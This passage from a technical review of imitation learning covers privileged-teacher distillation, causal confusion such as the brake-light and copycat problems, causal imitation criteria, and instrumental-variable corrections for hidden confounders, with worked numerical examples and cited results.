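Training on labels from the student's own situations worked better than training on four times as many from the teacher's. The teacher succeeded in 96.7% of the scenes. On a physical arm, the final student succeeded in 90% of 40 trials and the teacher in 95%, but the teacher took almost three times as long because the arm had to keep moving out of the camera's way. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the hidden object positions from ordinary covariate shift.

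Noise in a robot's movements can make a teacher less useful. *To Distill or Decide?* compared imitation of a privileged teacher with direct reinforcement learning on a simulated walker, dog and humanoid. When movements were exact, DAgger, an imitation method, gave the best results in all three tasks and learned faster than reinforcement learning. When random noise was added to the motors of the humanoid and the dog, reinforcement learning overtook imitation as the noise increased. Without noise, each new observation permanently narrows down the robot's true state, but noise keeps creating new uncertainty that the teacher doesn't share.

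Teachers trained with more motor noise than the students would face produced better students than teachers trained for the students' exact conditions. A plausible reason is that a teacher trained with more noise acts more alike in similar states, so it matters less if the student confuses those states.

### When the student has to search

DAgger's labels show what an informed teacher would do, which can be bad advice for a student that first needs to find out what the teacher already knows. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, demonstrate this with a game on a nine-by-nine grid. The player starts in the centre and has 60 moves to reach a target corner, which only the teacher knows. The teacher always succeeded. Students succeeded 24% of the time when trained by cloning and 38% when trained with DAgger. A student trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher always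 found the corner.

The 24% is about what a player would score by heading for one corner at random and never trying another. This would fit latching, because in the teacher's games any step away from the centre reveals the target. DAgger removes that false clue but doesn't teach the student to search. Wherever the student stands, the target is equally likely to be any corner it hasn't tried, so the labels for the same situation point in different directions. The teacher knows the target, so its labels never show the student how to finish checking one corner and then move on to the next. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the students the same information as the teacher in this and three other tasks, the standard methods matched or approached the teacher's performance.

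The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that exact imitation may be impossible if the history doesn't reveal what the teacher knows. It recommends giving the student more sensors or training it to act robustly without the missing information. According to *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026), a common fix is to train the student further by reinforcement learning after imitation. Mammadov and colleagues instead restrict the teacher to information the student can also obtain. In the corner game, which leaves plenty of time to check all four corners (at most 28 moves), both the restricted teacher and its student succeeded every time.

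## Driving and the brake light: a similar failure with nothing hidden

A cloned policy can also be misled by its own past actions, even when the recordings contain everything the expert used. The best-known example is a thought experiment in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), in which two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other gets the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the expert's actions well, but the network with less information drives better, because the other has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

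### Why the light predicts so well

The light is an effect of braking, so each image shows what the driver did a moment earlier. Drivers seldom switch between braking and driving on, which makes the previous action a good guide to the next one. In an invented recording of 1,000 steps, suppose that pedestrians occupy a crossing half the time, and that the driver brakes exactly when someone is there:

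| Brake light | Crossing | Expert's action | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Occupied | Brake | 495 |
| On | Clear | Drive | 5 |
| Off | Clear | Drive | 495 |
| Off | Occupied | Brake | 5 |

A policy that copies the light is right 99% of the time. Looking at the crossing instead would always give the right answer if the network recognised pedestrians perfectly, but suppose it misreads 2% of images. When the light and the crossing seem to disagree, a misreading (0.99 × 0.02) is then about twice as likely as a real switch by the driver (0.01 × 0.98). The policy is therefore most accurate if it always follows the light and ignores the road.

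When this policy drives, it repeats its first action forever. If it starts with the brake on, it never moves, and if it starts with the brake off, it never stops for anyone. Held-out recordings don't reveal this because the light and the crossing nearly always match while the expert is driving. If the network misread fewer than 1% of images, the best prediction would be based on the crossing instead of the light.

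### More information, lower scores

The brake light is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues tested the effect in five simulated tasks: MountainCar (a weak car has to rock its way up a hill), Hopper (a one-legged robot), and the Atari games *Pong*, *Enduro* and *UpNDown*. In one version of each task, the learner also saw the expert's previous action, as an extra number or a small symbol on the screen. In the other, random noise replaced the number, or the screen had no symbol. Both versions used the same network designs and demonstrations.

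All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. The policies that weren't given the previous action as an input approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Those given it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In *Pong*, the policy given the previous action predicted the expert's actions better but played worse.

*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) repeated the Atari test with human players and 15 games. The symbol lowered the average score of plain cloning in every game, from 1% in *Freeway* to 64% in *Demon Attack*.

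De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the driving scenes of *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy given the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without them, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

### Finding the causes by trial

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to learn a policy for every possible set of causes and then find out which one works. Each input either influences the expert's action or does not, so n inputs give 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. One network can cover them all:

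```
action  =  f( X ⊙ G, G )        X = the inputs,  G = a 0 or 1 for each input
```

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying item by item, which sets every input marked 0 to zero. Training draws a new G at random each time, so the network learns to act on any subset of its inputs. MountainCar has three inputs (position, velocity and the previous action), so there are eight possible graphs. The correct graph keeps position and velocity.

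The learner then chooses a graph in one of two ways. It can run a policy for an episode, note the total reward, and use a linear regression to estimate how much each input helps or hurts. Because the regression adds up a separate contribution from each input, 30 inputs need only 30 weights, even though they allow about a billion graphs. Or it can ask the expert what to do in the situations where the candidate policies disagree most, and keep the graph whose policy best matches the answers.

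On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial episodes were enough to identify the correct graph and bring scores close to those of the unconfounded version. GAIL, the adversarial method, needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper, though it had no access to rewards. In one MountainCar comparison, 30 trial episodes gave a score of −137 and 20 expert queries gave −140 (higher is better). DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

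The method worked less well on images. A separate network first had to compress them into 30 or 50 numbers, which lowered scores somewhat. Trial runs then removed the remaining gap in *Pong* and *UpNDown* and narrowed it in *Enduro*, but expert queries did not help in any of the Atari games. The method also needs each input to stand for one thing. Mixing the three MountainCar inputs together lowered the scores to −145 with trial runs and −165 with queries.

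A statistical analysis of the recordings could not replace the trials. A standard test checks whether an input still helps to predict the action once the previous state and action are known. In MountainCar, the previous state and action fully determine the current position and velocity, so the test wrongly rules out both as causes. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use a milder intervention, setting the system's starting state. Their method needs no rewards or expert queries, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, it never masks an input the expert relies on. They demonstrated it on two simple control tasks.

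### The copycat problem

A learner can often work out the previous action even when no light or symbol shows it. Two successive images show how a car is moving, and so whether the driver was accelerating. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call the resulting failure the copycat problem. Their example is a car that waits at a red light and moves off when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action correctly predicts every step of this recording but one, yet if it were driving, it would never move off.

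Wen and colleagues tested whether imitation learners were repeating past actions in six simulated robot tasks where the learners saw joint positions but not velocities. They trained a clone of each expert to act on the last two observations, then trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. The clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's in every task, with an error about 8 times smaller on Hopper and 38 times smaller on the humanoid. In the cheetah task, some clones never started moving.

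Their remedy adds a second network, an adversary, that is trained to recover the previous action from the policy's internal summary of its observations. Training penalises the policy when the adversary succeeds. The adversary is also given the next action, so the policy only has to discard information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already reveal. A further penalty limits how much information the summary holds.

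| Task | Cloning, one observation | Cloning, two observations | Two observations with the remedy | DAgger, 1,000 queries | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 812 (500,000 queries) | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −15 | −10 |
| Walker | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
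| Half-cheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

The second observation helped plain cloning in five of the six tasks, because a single observation doesn't show how fast the joints are moving. So copying removed only part of the benefit of history here. The remedy recovered much of what was lost, except on the humanoid and Reacher. Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement yet on tasks with images.

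Prediction accuracy was again a poor guide to reward. On Hopper, a version with only the adversary had ten times the error of plain cloning in predicting held-out expert actions, but earned more than twice the reward.

A simpler remedy is to randomly hide the past during training. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a driving system by Bansal and colleagues that dropped the car's past positions from half of its training examples. Versions of this idea did worse in both de Haan's and Wen's experiments than the remedies they proposed.

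### Three regimes of covariate shift

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that none of this is a causal problem. The confounder in de Haan and colleagues' diagram is the previous state and action, and the recordings contain both. If the learner sees everything the expert used and the data cover every situation, fitting frequencies is enough to give the right policy. In the table of 1,000 steps, the expert always drives on when the light is on and the crossing is clear, so a perfect predictor would too.

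On this view, the failure comes from limited data or from a network that cannot match the expert. The learner makes few errors, but it makes them when the expert switches actions, and feedback then multiplies them. A car that brakes by mistake turns on its own brake light, which makes it brake again. Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes by how much harm this feedback can do. As before, ε is the error rate in the expert's situations and T is the number of steps. C is the largest factor by which any situation is more common for the learner than for the expert.

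| Regime | Can the learner match the expert's policy? | Does the expert visit every situation the learner reaches? | Limit on cloning's mistakes | What is sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Falls to 0 as ε does | Enough demonstrations |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least occasionally | T × C × ε, or T²ε if that is smaller | Demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | T²ε | An expert who answers queries |

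With an error rate of one in a thousand, 1,000 steps and C = 5, the limit is 5 mistakes in the Goldilocks regime and 1,000 in the hard regime, one at every step.

Spencer and colleagues propose a family of methods called ALICE for the Goldilocks regime. The simplest version runs the learner in a simulator and weights each recorded step by how often the learner is in that situation relative to the expert. Suppose the car at the crossing is stuck with its brake on. It spends about 500 of 1,000 steps with the light on and the crossing clear, while the expert spent 5, so each of those 5 recorded steps gets a weight of 100. A policy that copies the light is now wrong for half the total weight, while one that reads the crossing is wrong for only 2%, so retraining favours reading the crossing. The new policy reaches different situations, so the procedure repeats. If the ratios are accurate, the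 limit on mistakes falls to about Tε.

Spencer and colleagues report no test in which ALICE beats cloning, because plain cloning already did so well on the standard benchmarks. With 25 demonstrations, cloning scored −107.8 on MountainCar without the previous action and −105.4 with it, compared with the expert's −99.6. They attribute the earlier failures to weaker optimisation and unsuitable networks. Their evidence is less clear on harder tasks, where adding the previous action lowered the average score from 3,353 to 2,920 on the ant and from 5,349 to 4,451 on the walker, but the scores varied so much that chance could explain both drops.

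They also point out that Wen and colleagues' policy did about as well as DAgger in many tasks even without the adversary. This is true of the half-cheetah, where the policy scored 1,260 and DAgger 1,270, but not of the walker, where the policy scored 962 and DAgger 2,170.

### Would unlimited expert data remove the failure?

We can settle much of the disagreement by asking what would happen if the learner predicted the expert perfectly from unlimited demonstrations. The brake-light failure would disappear, as long as the expert sometimes reached each combination of light and road that the learner meets. Copying would also disappear in a robot that can work out everything it needs from its last two observations. Spencer and colleagues are right about these cases, and this also explains why more demonstrations helped in some of de Haan and colleagues' tests.

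The opposite is true of the icy road. A perfect predictor still infers a dry road from fast driving, because that inference is correct among informed drivers. Spencer and colleagues accept that an unobserved confounder would lead to poor performance even with infinite data.

A small change to the brake light example introduces a hidden confounder. Suppose fog on the camera causes the 2% of misread images, while the driver sees the crossing clearly. No amount of training can bring the error below 2%, and the light remains the better predictor. The pedestrian is now partly a hidden variable, and the policy treats its own braking as evidence that someone is there. Real driving data probably contain both problems, and we can't tell them apart from a result like the one from *Grand Theft Auto V*, because past positions reveal past actions in either case.

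Vuorio and colleagues came close to running this test in their experiments with the simulated cheetah. Cloning kept up with DAgger in the version with an accurate speed signal, so by this standard that version had at most an ordinary shortage of data. The noisy version had a hidden confounder by the same standard.

The terminology is less settled. In a footnote, Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion unrelated to "observational confounding", without explaining the difference. Their own account of self-delusion depends on a hidden confounder, so they can't mean that it involves none. They may mean that observational confounding distorts what an analyst concludes from recorded data, while self-delusion starts only when a model adds its own actions to the record.

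More recent work uses one framework for both. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes privileged information from noise, and θ in Ortega and colleagues' examples counts as privileged information. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* uses the same framework and treats noise in the recordings as a special case. The brake light with a clear view falls outside this framework because nothing is hidden. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) likewise describes causal confusion as a problem that arises without latent variables.

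The distinction affects which remedy will work. Masking the dashboard fixes the brake-light failure because the driver never needed the light. In the five-armed bandit, hiding the model's past pulls would make the payouts useless, because a payout is informative only when paired with the arm that produced it. DAgger works in both cases.

### Following the expert's eyes, and remembering past actions

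Banayeeanzade and colleagues' method, GABRIL, uses an eye tracker to find out what the expert relied on. It turns the recorded gaze into a heat map for each image and adds a penalty during training:

```
loss  =  error in predicting the action  +  λ × mismatch between the network's activity and the gaze map
```

λ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy doesn't need gaze data once it is trained. With a symbol on the screen showing the previous action, GABRIL scored an average of 27% above plain cloning across the 15 Atari games, compared with 13% on the normal screens. Combining GABRIL with an earlier gaze-based method raised the gain to 33% with the symbol and 23% without. But the symbol still hurt performance, and in 11 of the 15 games GABRIL with the symbol scored below plain cloning on the normal screens.

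The researchers also recorded 200 demonstrations in CARLA, a driving simulator. GABRIL improved the driving score by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% under new combinations of weather and lighting, although they trained only one model per method. They state that GABRIL is not designed for the copycat problem. Gaze can steer a network away from a symbol in the corner of the screen, but a network that infers the previous action from the movement of the road may be using the same part of the image the expert looked at.

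Some newer policies have the opposite fault and depend too little on their previous actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied a test like Wen and colleagues' to two types of robot policy. Policies that directly output a single best action still copied too much. Diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually refining random noise, depended on their previous actions 10 to 100 times less than the expert did. Torne and colleagues therefore trained diffusion policies to predict their past actions as well as their future ones, which is almost the reverse of Wen and colleagues' remedy.

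Torne and colleagues tested their policies on four real-robot tasks that required memory, such as counting scoops. The new policies succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 15% for policies without history. Policies that had the history but not the extra training task almost always failed on three of the four tasks. A past action can be a misleading shortcut, but it can also be the only record of which plan the robot has started. Mark and colleagues try to keep the useful part of the history by giving the policy only a few key past images, which a vision-language model selects. Torne and colleagues assume that the history contains everything the robot needs to know, so their method does not address experts who act on information the robot cannot observe.

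## Hidden wind: corrections that rest on a known causal structure

A designer who can't question the expert, and whose recordings don't determine the right policy, can still add knowledge about how the hidden variable works. This knowledge may be a causal diagram, which shows what influences what, or an assumption about how long a disturbance lasts. Researchers have based corrections on each, often with wind as the hidden variable.

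### When a learner can match the expert at all

A learner can sometimes imitate an expert exactly without observing everything the expert does. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who reacts to car horns and a learner that has cameras but no microphone. In the paper's simplified model, there is a car ahead, behind and to the side, each with probability 1/2. A horn sounds when the number of cars is odd, and the driver always acts correctly by following the horn. A learner with cameras in all three directions can work out whether a horn is sounding and copy the driver exactly. Without the side camera, the horn is equally likely to be sounding or silent whatever the other two cameras show, so every policy is right only half the time.

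*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a similar example based on drone footage of highways. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail lights that drivers watch. In one model of this situation, the expert always succeeds, but a perfect clone succeeds half the time.

They call the expert's performance imitable if the recordings determine a policy that gives the same distribution of outcomes as the expert's, in every causal model that fits the diagram. The recordings need not include the outcome, because the aim is only to do as well as the expert. For a single action, the following test decides whether this is possible:

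1. Choose a set of variables that the learner can see before it acts.
2. Delete the arrows that lead out of the action, which leaves only the non-causal links between the action and the outcome.
3. Check whether the action still carries information about the outcome for someone who knows the chosen variables.

If it carries none, cloning the expert from those variables alone matches the expert's performance. Zhang and colleagues call this test the π-backdoor criterion, and it adapts the back-door adjustment from the two-box game. They also prove that if no set of variables passes, the expert's performance is not imitable. The three camera views pass because they determine the horn. In the box game no set passes, because the learner sees nothing that reveals the tip. If the learner sees everything the expert used and no hidden noise disturbs the action, the expert's own inputs pass, which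 justifies ordinary behavioural cloning.

A learner may be unable to imitate an expert even when the effects of actions can be predicted. Zhang and colleagues describe a causal diagram in which an analyst could calculate the result of any policy from recordings, but no policy available to the learner would match the expert, because the expert reacts to a coin toss that the learner can't see.

A negative answer means only that, in at least one causal model with this diagram, no learner can match the expert exactly. The five-armed bandit fails the test because no uninformed learner can match the expert on the first pull, yet an interventional learner eventually reaches the expert's success rate. Zhang and colleagues also show that the frequencies in the recordings sometimes make imitation possible where the diagram alone does not.

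### Several actions in a row

When there are several actions, checking each against the original diagram is not enough, because the learner also replaces the expert at every later step. Kumor and colleagues give an example with two hidden coins. The expert's first action copies the first coin. A visible signal then shows whether the coins differ, and the second action copies the signal. The outcome is good only if the two actions together reveal the second coin, as the expert's actions always do. A learner can copy the signal but must guess the first action, so it succeeds half the time. This diagram still passes an older version of the back-door test, which was designed for estimating the effects of several actions.

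Their replacement, the sequential π-backdoor criterion, works backwards from the last action:

1. Find a set of visible variables that passes the single-action test for the last action.
2. Redraw the diagram so that the last action depends on this set and no longer on the expert's inputs.
3. Test the action before it in the new diagram. It passes if some visible set removes its non-causal links to the outcome, or if it no longer influences the outcome at all.
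4. Redraw the diagram again and continue until the first action.

The second way of passing lets a later action make up for an earlier one. Suppose the learner has to take its first action before a useful clue appears. It may guess wrongly, but if its second action can rely on the clue alone, the mistake may not affect the outcome.

Kumor and colleagues prove that the criterion is both necessary and sufficient, and they give an efficient algorithm for applying it. They sampled 10,000 random causal models for each of several small diagrams. In one diagram, a later action could repair an earlier one, a case the single-action test had wrongly classified as impossible. Cloning from the variables their criterion selected missed the expert's average outcome by 0.04%, which is about the sampling error, while cloning from all visible variables missed it by 0.26%. That loss is still small, so choosing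 the wrong inputs did little harm in a typical random model. The learners that succeed only half the time come from models designed as worst cases.

### An ant, a compass and the wind

In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim apply the criterion to much longer tasks. A simulated ant robot has up to 1,000 steps to reach a goal in a maze. A wind that neither the expert nor the imitator observes pushes the ant and changes how hard the goal is to reach. The expert knows which way the ant's body is facing, but the imitator instead gets a compass reading that the wind disturbs.

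```
orientation → expert's turn      orientation → compass      expert's turn → success
wind → success                   wind → compass
```

The compass helps to predict the expert's turns because both depend on the ant's orientation. But the compass itself influences nothing, and two arrows meet at it, which makes it what causal researchers call a collider. If nobody looks at the compass, the wind and the orientation are unrelated. Once someone knows the reading, they become related. If the compass points east and the ant is facing north, for example, the wind must be disturbing the needle. Using the compass therefore opens a path between the turn and success that has nothing to do with the effect of turning:

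```
expert's turn  ←  orientation  →  compass  ←  wind  →  success
```

The criterion leaves out the compass because this path stays closed without it. The imitator keeps the ant's position, joint angles and velocities. This solution is still imperfect because the ant's hidden orientation also affects how it moves. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* states that the exact condition for imitability fails here and relies on the remaining variables for a good approximation.

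A one-step example in the paper's appendix quantifies the damage exactly. The ant reaches a junction with two routes. The exposed route succeeds only in calm weather, while the sheltered one succeeds three times in four regardless of the wind. During the demonstrations the wind blows a quarter of the time, so both routes are equally good. The expert takes the route it is facing, which is the sheltered one two-thirds of the time. The compass shows which route the ant is facing, but the reading is reversed when the wind blows.

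In the recordings, the expert takes the sheltered route in 6 out of 7 cases when the compass points to it, and the exposed route in 3 out of 5 cases when the compass points there. An imitator that has to commit to one prediction will therefore follow the compass. The table compares policies before and after the wind picks up:

| Policy | Success when the wind blows 1/4 of the time | Success when it blows 3/4 of the time |
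|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Imitator without the compass, choosing routes as often as the expert | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Imitator without the compass, always taking the expert's commoner route | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Imitator that follows the compass | 0.688 | 0.396 |

In two-thirds of windy cases, the compass misleads the imitator into sending the ant down the exposed route, which always fails in wind. Even when the wind is unchanged, the imitator's performance drops from 0.750 to 0.688, which a developer could easily mistake for noise in the evaluation.

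Giving some recorded situations more weight, as Spencer and colleagues proposed for the brake light, would not help here. Tagor and colleagues prove that following the compass is the best prediction for each reading separately, so it remains the best under any weighting. A sequence model that sees the whole history would not help either, because nothing in its training would lead it to ignore the compass.

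In the junction example, the orientation influences only the expert's action and the wind influences only the outcome, so neither hidden variable confounds the action and the outcome. The imitator creates the link by using the compass, and it can remove the link by dropping one input. In contrast, a driver's knowledge of invisible ice influences the driving directly, and no choice of inputs removes that influence. The ant's error also isn't self-delusion, because it doesn't depend on who chose the earlier actions.

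Finding the exact set of inputs to use becomes slow in long tasks. The calculation took just over four hours for 2,000 steps, and the set grows with every step. Tagor and colleagues therefore solve the problem for a short window, which takes seconds, and reuse the answer throughout the episode. They prove that this is valid if every influence, hidden or visible, fades within the window and the causal structure is the same at each step.

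### How the imitators did in the mazes

The researchers used two ant mazes and two mazes for a humanoid robot. In the humanoid mazes, hidden ground tremors replace the wind, and a vibration sensor replaces the compass. They trained four imitation methods with and without the misleading sensor, then tested them after the wind or tremors had changed. The methods were cloning, GAIL (the adversarial method), SQIL and IQ-Learn. SQIL and IQ-Learn learn how valuable each action is from the expert's recordings and the learner's own attempts. To do this, SQIL gives a reward of 1 for each step in the expert's recordings and 0 for each of the learner's own steps.

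| Method | Uses the misleading sensor | Practises in the maze | Medium ant | Large ant | Medium humanoid | Large humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | – | – | 87.6% | 55.9% | 33.8% | 7.0% |
| Causal cloning | No | No | 77.9% | 39.8% | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| Causal GAIL | No | Yes | 74.1% | 7.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Causal SQIL | No | Yes | 90.7% | 45.0% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| Causal IQ-Learn | No | Yes | 84.3% | 58.9% | 19.1% | 3.0% |
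| Plain cloning | Yes | No | 0% | 0% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| Plain GAIL | Yes | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain SQIL | Yes | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Plain IQ-Learn | Yes | Yes | 0% | 0% | 2.4% | 0% |

In the medium ant maze, cloning failed completely with the compass as an input but reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate without it. Causal cloning reached only 71.2% in the large ant maze and 30.8% in the medium humanoid maze. It often followed the expert's path at first and then drifted away, an ordinary compounding error that a better choice of inputs doesn't address.

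The two new methods, causal SQIL and causal IQ-Learn, reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average. That figure matches their total success across the four mazes divided by the expert's total, a calculation that gives the easier ant mazes more weight. Causal cloning reached 74% by the same measure. In the medium humanoid maze, the new methods reached only 73% and 57%. They also had the advantage of practising in the maze for up to two million steps each, which cloning did not do. They needed this practice, but no task rewards or answers from the expert.

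The large humanoid maze provides little evidence about any of the methods. The expert succeeded only 7% of the time there, and each imitator was tested on only 100 episodes, so plain cloning's 5% is not clearly worse than the best causal method's 8%.

During training, the wind followed the same pattern as in the demonstrations, and the methods that used the compass earned about as much reward as those that didn't. They did worse than the other methods only when the wind changed, so a developer who tested in the original conditions would have had no reason to drop the compass.

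How badly the plain methods failed also depended on how strongly the wind disturbed the compass, which the researchers varied. At 15% of the full disturbance, plain SQIL and plain IQ-Learn succeeded about 80% of the time in the medium ant maze, close to their causal versions, and plain GAIL beat causal GAIL by 80.5% to 76.6%. At 50%, plain SQIL and plain IQ-Learn never succeeded. In the large ant maze, using the compass hurt performance even at 15%, where the best plain method succeeded 21.2% of the time and the best causal one 51.8%. Small errors add up over a long task, but a slightly unreliable sensor can be worth keeping on a short one.

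### An earlier state as an instrument

Sometimes a policy needs the very input that misleads it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot trying to fly a quadcopter in a straight line on a windy day. A gust that has pushed the aircraft to the left may still be pushing it left a moment later, so in the recordings, being on the left is correlated with moving further left, even though the pilot was steering right. The policy needs to know the aircraft's position, but cloning from it mixes the pilot's intentions with the effects of the wind.

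Here the expert doesn't know about the hidden variable either, so the learner has nothing to gain by inferring it from the expert's behaviour. The goal is to recover what the pilot meant to do in each position. DAgger could find this out by asking. Swamy and colleagues instead use an instrumental variable, a tool that economists developed for data they could not collect by experiment. An instrument is a source of variation in the input that has nothing to do with the confounder. It must meet three conditions, and in this case the aircraft's position one step earlier can meet all of them:

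- It is independent of the noise in the current action. The earlier position reflects only older gusts.
- It affects the current action only through the current position.
- It helps to predict the current position.

An invented example shows the calculation. Let s be the distance in metres to the right of the intended line, a the sideways movement in one step and u a series of independent gusts, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The pilot always tries to steer back half the distance, and each gust affects two successive movements:

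```
aₜ    =  −0.5 × sₜ  +  uₜ  +  uₜ₋₁
sₜ₊₁  =  sₜ + aₜ
```

The gust uₜ₋₁ appears in the current movement, but it was also part of the previous movement and so helped to determine the current position. After the aircraft has flown for a while, the variance of its position settles at 4, and the calculations are:

```
Ordinary regression of aₜ on sₜ
   covariance of sₜ with the wind in aₜ   =  1
   slope   =  (−0.5 × 4 + 1) / 4          =  −0.25

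With sₜ₋₁ as the instrument
   covariance of sₜ₋₁ with sₜ             =  0.5 × 4 + 1     =   3
   covariance of sₜ₋₁ with aₜ             =  −0.5 × 3 + 0    =  −1.5
   slope   =  −1.5 / 3                    =  −0.5
```

Ordinary regression finds that an aircraft 4 metres to the right moves back by only 1 metre on average. The pilot steers it back 2 metres, but the gust that helped to carry it there pushes it 1 metre further right. Using the aircraft's position one step earlier as the instrument means grouping the recordings by that position. An aircraft that was 4 metres to the right one step earlier is now 3 metres to the right on average and moves back by 1.5 metres, half the distance, as the pilot intended. The gusts that carried it to its earlier position no longer affect its current movement, and the newer ones average out.

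The wrong slope predicts the recordings better. Its mean squared error is 1.75, compared with 2 for the pilot's true rule, because it uses the position as a clue to the wind. In flight, though, it corrects too weakly. In the same wind, the variance of position would double from 4 to 8, so the typical distance from the line would rise from 2 metres to 2.8.

If gusts last longer, the instrument must be a position from further back, which is less correlated with the current position. In this example, the correlation falls from 0.75 at one step back to 0.375 at two. Both instruments give the right slope with unlimited data, but the second needs more recordings to estimate it reliably.

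Real policies are rarely linear, so Swamy and colleagues developed two methods for more general ones. DoubIL uses a learned model or a simulator to generate possible current states from an earlier state, then trains the policy on these instead of the recorded states. ResiduIL needs no simulator and trains the policy against a second network that detects errors an earlier state could predict. Both methods did better than behavioural cloning on simulated control tasks.

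The diagram alone is not enough to recover what the pilot intended, because the hidden wind influences both the state and the action. Swamy and colleagues can go further than the π-backdoor criterion because they assume that the wind adds to the pilot's intended action. Without that assumption, the recordings would give only upper and lower limits on the intended action.

### Confounders that the expert sees and does not see

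Real recordings may contain both kinds of hidden variable. Shao and colleagues give the example of an airline whose experts set profit margins. The experts know about seasonal demand and special events, which are missing from the data. Final ticket prices also reflect changing operating costs, which the experts don't know when they set the margin. Demand is an expert-observable confounder and the cost an expert-unobservable one, and the recorded action combines them:

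```
recorded action  =  expert's choice (state, what only the expert sees)  +  noise that nobody sees
```

The two need opposite treatment. The learner should use the history to infer demand, because it explains the expert's choices, but should not reproduce the effect of operating costs. Cloning from the history does both at once. The method that Shao and colleagues propose, DML-IL, assumes that noise more than a known number of steps apart, k, is independent. The history up to k steps ago then serves as the instrument, and training has two stages:

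1. A first model learns to generate the most recent k steps from the history before them.
2. The policy learns to predict the expert's next action from these generated histories.

The generated steps don't contain the particular gusts or costs that affected the recorded action, so the policy can't learn to reproduce them. The older history still carries information about demand.

Shao and colleagues tested DML-IL on a simulated ticket-pricing task and on three simulated robots, the ant, half-cheetah and hopper, whose target speeds changed during each episode. Only the expert had access to the target speed, and noise disturbed both states and actions. Each method trained on 40 demonstrations of 500 steps. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert without noise scores 1, cloning scored little better than random, with or without the history. ResiduIL removed much of the noise but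 could not recover the information that only the expert had, so it scored between cloning and DML-IL. DML-IL scored highest on all four tasks, with 0.72 on the half-cheetah and 0.62 on ticket pricing when the noise lasted ten steps.

Its advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer. With k = 20 on ticket pricing, it did about as well as ResiduIL, because a history that ends 20 steps ago carries little information about current demand. Two other algorithms for solving the same equations did poorly on the ant, with prediction errors only slightly lower than cloning's.

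As Shao and colleagues claim, their framework includes the settings of Ortega and colleagues and of Vuorio and colleagues, but DML-IL does not solve self-delusion. Without noise, it aims for the same policy as ordinary cloning with a history, and that policy latches in the five-armed bandit. The experiments could not expose this weakness because the researchers had rescaled the robots' recorded positions by the target speed so that the learner could infer that speed, which only the expert was meant to know.

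### What the designer has to know

All these methods depend on knowledge that the recordings can't supply. For the mazes, Tagor and colleagues assume that the designer has the correct causal diagram. They list this as a limitation and warn that leaving out an arrow from a confounder to the action can bias the policy. They consider learning the diagram from data an open problem.

In the junction example, the right policy depends on whether the causal graph has an arrow from the compass to the expert's action. Suppose the expert had steered by the compass all along, following it in 6 out of 7 cases when it pointed to the sheltered route and in 3 out of 5 when it pointed to the exposed one. The imitator's recordings would look exactly the same, but the compass would now be one of the expert's inputs, and the criterion would require the imitator to use it. Choosing the right policy therefore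 requires knowing what the expert was looking at.

Kumor and colleagues reply that this requirement is fundamental, because any agent that acts in an environment with hidden variables must get the extra knowledge from somewhere. The two-box game supports them, since the same recordings fit two worlds that call for different predictions. This justifies making some assumption, but it doesn't show that designers will usually have the right one. A robot's builder may well know that a compass has no effect on the maze, but it is much harder to know everything that influenced a human demonstrator.

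Instrumental variables don't need a full causal diagram, but they require stronger assumptions about the noise. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* therefore describes them as complementary to methods that use a diagram. Shao and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for wind, which shifts an aircraft's position additively, and for costs, which add up in money. They accept that their method doesn't suit much of healthcare, where hidden factors often interact in more complicated ways.

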